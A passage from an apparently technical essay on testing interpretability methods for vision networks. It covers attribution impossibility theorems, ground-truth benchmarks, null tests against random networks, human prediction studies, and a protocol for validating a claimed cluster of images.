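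Some similarity after randomisation is also correct. The duck's bill doesn't activate the stalk channel, so that channel's score is 0 whatever its weight. In ResNet-34, shortcuts carry activations around each block of layers, so when Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer, the logits still correlated with the originals and the heatmap rightly stayed much the same. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on how one randomises the weights. The check is best used to reject a method whose scores stay the same even when the network's output has changed completely.

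### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably show how a model would respond to a change in its input. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and *linear*. Complete here means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over a chosen baseline. Linear means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.
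- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Integrated gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one input increases slightly, and decides from the attribution alone. Whatever rule the user follows,

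specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of answering "falls" across all models whose output falls, and specificity is its lowest chance of answering "rises" across all models whose output rises. No rule has a better guarantee than a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on both.

A complete attribution method can give an input the same score in two models that respond differently to a small change in that input. Suppose each model takes a single input z, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The first model returns 2z. The second returns 6z up to z = 1 and 8 − 2z after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 4 at the input, so a complete method must give the input a score of 4 in each case. But a slightly larger input raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second.

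The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show that attributions are wrong for a typical trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained networks on eight standard datasets and changed one input at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing when used to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output. On images, the plain gradient and the other methods they tried were also close to guessing. However, they treated each pixel as a separate input, and one pixel usually matters much less than one channel.

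The theorem does not apply to attributions between adjacent layers. A feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the units directly below, with known weights, so the set of possible models is not rich in the sense the theorem requires. Dividing a unit's score by its activation gives its weight, which predicts the effect of any change to that unit. If the unit is inactive, its score is 0 and the weight cannot be calculated from it, but the weight can be looked up in the network.

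Integrated gradients across several layers can meet the theorem's conditions. Gradient × activation is not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover it. Dividing its score by the activation gives the gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Deleting a unit is a large change, though, and the predicted effect can be far off, as with the warm-colour unit, which had a score of 12 but an effect of 4. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then changing the input many times and recording the output. Removal and patching tests apply this approach to the units that an attribution picks out.

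### Benchmarks with known answers

Directly measuring the accuracy of attributions requires a model whose correct attributions are known. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses small hand-built models, so the correct attributions follow from a formula. They still depend on a convention, because they are relative to a baseline, usually zero. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead intervenes on each input and defines its correct attribution as the effect on the model's prediction.

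For a larger network, one can plant a cue in the training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure from text classification: add a known shortcut, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attributions rank it near the top. Verifying that the model uses the shortcut is essential because a network may not learn to use a planted cue.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler ran a test of this kind on their network that relied on coloured patches to tell cats from dogs. Four attribution methods, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, put almost all of their scores inside the patch. However, *Feature salience* (2026) found that attributions depended more on how conspicuous a feature was than on how informative it was. It compared networks trained with a watermark that gives away the answer, with a watermark that is useless for the task, and with no watermark. A bright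 patch might therefore get high scores even from a network that did not use it, so a fair test would include such a network.

Other recent benchmarks compare heatmaps with the outline of the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 images, and one of its scores measures whether the heatmap falls on the object. This score is a poor measure of faithfulness. If a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag, the correct heatmap lies outside the horse and is marked down.

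*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), which compares 15 methods, distinguishes three requirements for a heatmap: it should highlight the pixels the classifier relies on, fall on the object, and change when the target is a different category. The last requirement is also useful for features. If two features that respond to different images have nearly the same attribution vector for one image, the vector may reflect the image more than it reflects either feature.

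All these benchmarks score attributions to a model's inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about the attributions to hidden units that PURE, DUNE and the attribution atlas use.

### Whether the groups are real

Correct attributions can still produce meaningless groups, because k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests. The simplest check is to repeat the clustering with different random starts, settings and samples of images. Bağcı and colleagues found that DUNE's subunits were about 92% similar across runs, but all the runs used the same images.

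Any measure of agreement between runs has to account for chance. Suppose two unrelated procedures each put 90% of the images in one group and 10% in another. They will still agree on about 70% of image pairs, meaning that both put the two images in the same group or both put them in different groups. Adjusted measures subtract the agreement expected by chance, but *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) shows that the result depends on which random clusterings are used as the baseline. With tumour data, the same method could seem better than chance under one baseline and worse than chance under another.

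Agreement is also not enough, because a method can split a continuous range of images at the same place every time. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) addresses this problem for attribution vectors from many models trained on the same cancer data. The procedure tries two to eight clusters, calculates the average silhouette score for each number, and reports more than one cluster only if the best score is at least 0.15. If the score keeps rising up to the largest number tried, or hardly changes, k-means is probably splitting a connected structure.

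A result of one cluster could mean that all the vectors are similar or that they are scattered with no pattern. Bensmail distinguishes these cases by rescaling each vector **s**ᵢ to length 1 and measuring the length of the average:

ρ = ‖ (1/n) Σ **s**ᵢ / ‖**s**ᵢ‖ ‖

If all the vectors point the same way, ρ is 1. For the clock and cauliflower vectors, (6, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 6, 1, 0), it is 0.72. Each real cluster should have a ρ closer to 1 than the whole set does.

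A stronger test is to cluster half of the images, fix the cluster centres, and assign each held-out image to the nearest centre. If the groups are real, the held-out images should lie clearly closer to their own centre than to the others. Planting cues in the images is an even better test because the true groups are known. Delzer and Bender found that Spectral Relevance Analysis often failed to recover such groups.

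### Comparing with an untrained network

A group can be stable, distinct and present in new images without reflecting anything the network has learned. For example, even a network with random weights will process photographs of clocks similarly, because the photographs resemble one another.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to predict where the feature activates in other text. In many settings, these predictions scored similarly for trained and random models, and they scored near chance only in a control that replaced every word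 with fresh random noise.

However, features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The scores also differed more between trained and random versions of the smaller models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high score does not by itself show that a feature comes from learned computation.

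*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every analysis on a randomised network as well. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. For attribution clusters, an equivalent test could work as follows:

1. Choose a measure in advance, such as the average silhouette score, and calculate it for the trained feature's clusters.
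2. Give the network random weights and pick a unit in the same layer. Find the images that activate it most, compute their attribution vectors and cluster them with the same settings.
3. Repeat this for B random networks, and count the number b whose clusters score at least as high as the real ones.

The p-value is then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

If none of 99 random networks scores as high as the real one, p is 0.01. Someone testing many features also has to correct for the number of tests, because about 20 of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer would reach p = 0.01 by chance.

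A stricter test than using fully random weights is to keep the trained network and the images but shuffle the target feature's weights among the upstream units. The upstream units still respond to clocks and cauliflowers. If the clusters are as clear as before, they come from the upstream activations rather than from this feature's particular weights.

Nobody appears to have published either test for clusters of attribution vectors across images. *VINE* (2019), a tool for models of tabular data, includes a related check. It divides the data into five random groups and measures how well its method describes them, to make sure it doesn't find convincing descriptions of meaningless groups. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with random divisions of a unit's weights, but only within a trained network. Dreyer and colleagues note that PURE still needs evaluation in controlled settings or with human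 feedback. Without a null test, some of the clusters in these studies could reflect similarities among photographs that would also produce clusters in an untrained network.

### Whether people can predict a response

A person who understands what activates a feature should be able to predict its response to new images. In the usual experiment, participants see a feature's highest- and lowest-ranked images and choose which of two new images activates it.

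Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this design. They replaced the top images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, apparently because they could use the lowest-ranked images to rule out an answer. An earlier study had reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 does better when those scores are compared with the new baselines, gaining about 26 points to ResNet-50's 23.

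Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests without a wrong answer to eliminate. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine top images and heatmaps for a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found. They then either clicked where the feature would respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The results come from 377 people and six vision transformers:

| Model | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
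|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People can predict where many features respond, but their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score and the lowest agreement. This matters for DUNE because its main experiments used DINOv2 and its example subunits were labeled by hand. The location score relies on an attribution method to determine the correct location, and that method could be wrong. However, scoring the clicks with a second attribution method ranked the models in broadly the same order.

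An experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) controls more tightly for irrelevant differences between images by using two copies of one photograph with different parts hidden. Its 174 participants judged which copy would activate the unit more. They were right more often after seeing images from the newer visualisation method that fixes the strength of each frequency than after seeing older feature visualisations.

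These experiments measure whether people understand a feature's high responses. Hamblin and colleagues found that people are much worse at recognising what inhibits a feature in later layers. None of the experiments tested whether people can tell apart two groups of images that activate a feature for different reasons. A new experiment could show participants images from one group, followed by two new images that activate the feature equally strongly, and ask which belongs to the group. Knowing roughly what the feature responds to would not be enough to answer correctly.

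### Whether a model can predict a response

Models can make such predictions for many more images. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing neurons in words, gives a neuron's description to SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. SigLIP predicts the neuron's activation for every image in a dataset, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The SIM@1 scores for DUNE come from a similar measure.

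According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), checking a description against just the top-activating images measures only *recall*, the share of strong responses that the description fits. Asking people about every image in the dataset would be more complete but expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (also published as *Beyond Top Activations*), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) cut the cost about 30-fold by selecting the images whose ratings would be most informative.

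Automatic scores also depend on details unrelated to the explanation. In a test on language models, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shortened the text samples from 64 tokens to 17, which raised the average score from about 0.38 to 0.47, with increases for 40 of 43 features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise found that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in such scores. The scores of two explanations are therefore comparable only if the same procedure produced both.

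### Deliberate manipulation

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead the researcher. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that one can alter an image to change the heatmap arbitrarily without changing the network's output. If the source layer is directly below the feature, an altered image can change the attribution vector only by changing the upstream activations, so the new vector accurately describes a different computation.

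Someone who controls the weights could also add two identical upstream units that respond to blue backgrounds, and connect them to the banana feature with weights of +10 and −10. Their contributions always cancel, so adding them doesn't change the feature's output. But if a picture's background gives each unit a value of 3, E+ and E− both increase by 30. Every photograph with a blue background would look tense, and clustering would separate images by background. Deleting one unit would seem to confirm that it matters. Deleting both would have no effect, which is another reason to test units in groups.

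*Feature Accentuation* found that a network processes synthetic images differently from photographs, which makes synthetic images open to manipulation. In principle, someone could train a network to recognise these images and respond to them differently, so that the visualisation shows something unrelated to what activates the feature in practice. Comparing the synthetic image with photographs that activate the feature would often reveal this, unless none of the photographs show what the person wants to hide.

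### A protocol for one claimed cluster

Suppose a researcher claims that one group of images activates the clock and cauliflower channel because the images contain glowing digits. The numbers of images and units below are only examples.

1. **Fix the claim and the settings.** The researcher chooses the source layer, the distance measure, the clustering method and the thresholds before looking at the groups. The sample should include weak responses and tense images as well as the top images. Half of it is set aside.
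2. **Test the attributions.** The researcher attributes the response to a layer several steps back, where removal is informative. In 50 images from the group, the ten units with the highest scores get their values from images that don't activate the channel. For comparison, the researcher patches ten random units with similar activations. If the response falls no further than in the comparison, even when larger sets of units are patched, the attribution is wrong.
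3. **Test the group.** The researcher assigns the held-out images to the centres found in the first half, then repeats the clustering with the channel's weights shuffled. The group fails if the new images are about equally close to both centres, or if shuffled weights often give clusters that are just as distinct.
4. **Test whether it is a separate reason.** Patching the units behind the clock responses should lower the response to clocks and leave the response to cauliflowers almost unchanged. If both fall by similar amounts, the two groups depend on the same units, and the claim of two separate reasons fails.
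5. **Test the meaning.** People who have seen only images from the group predict the channel's response to new photographs. A control group sees images from the middle of the ranking. If the first group does no better, the images have not conveyed a meaning that people can use.

The new photographs should distinguish the claimed meaning from its closest rival, which here is "digital clock":

| New photograph | Response if the cause is glowing digits | Response if the cause is a digital clock |
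|---|---|---|
| Digital clock, switched on | High | High |
| The same clock, switched off | Low | High |
| Scoreboard | High | Low |
| Clock with hands | Low | Low |

These are ordinary photographs, so they avoid the problem of unnatural edits. If the channel responds to the switched-off clock but not to the scoreboard, the label "glowing digits" is wrong, though the group may still be real. If the group fails in step 3, the channel may still respond to glowing digits, but the clustering isn't evidence that it does so for a separate reason.
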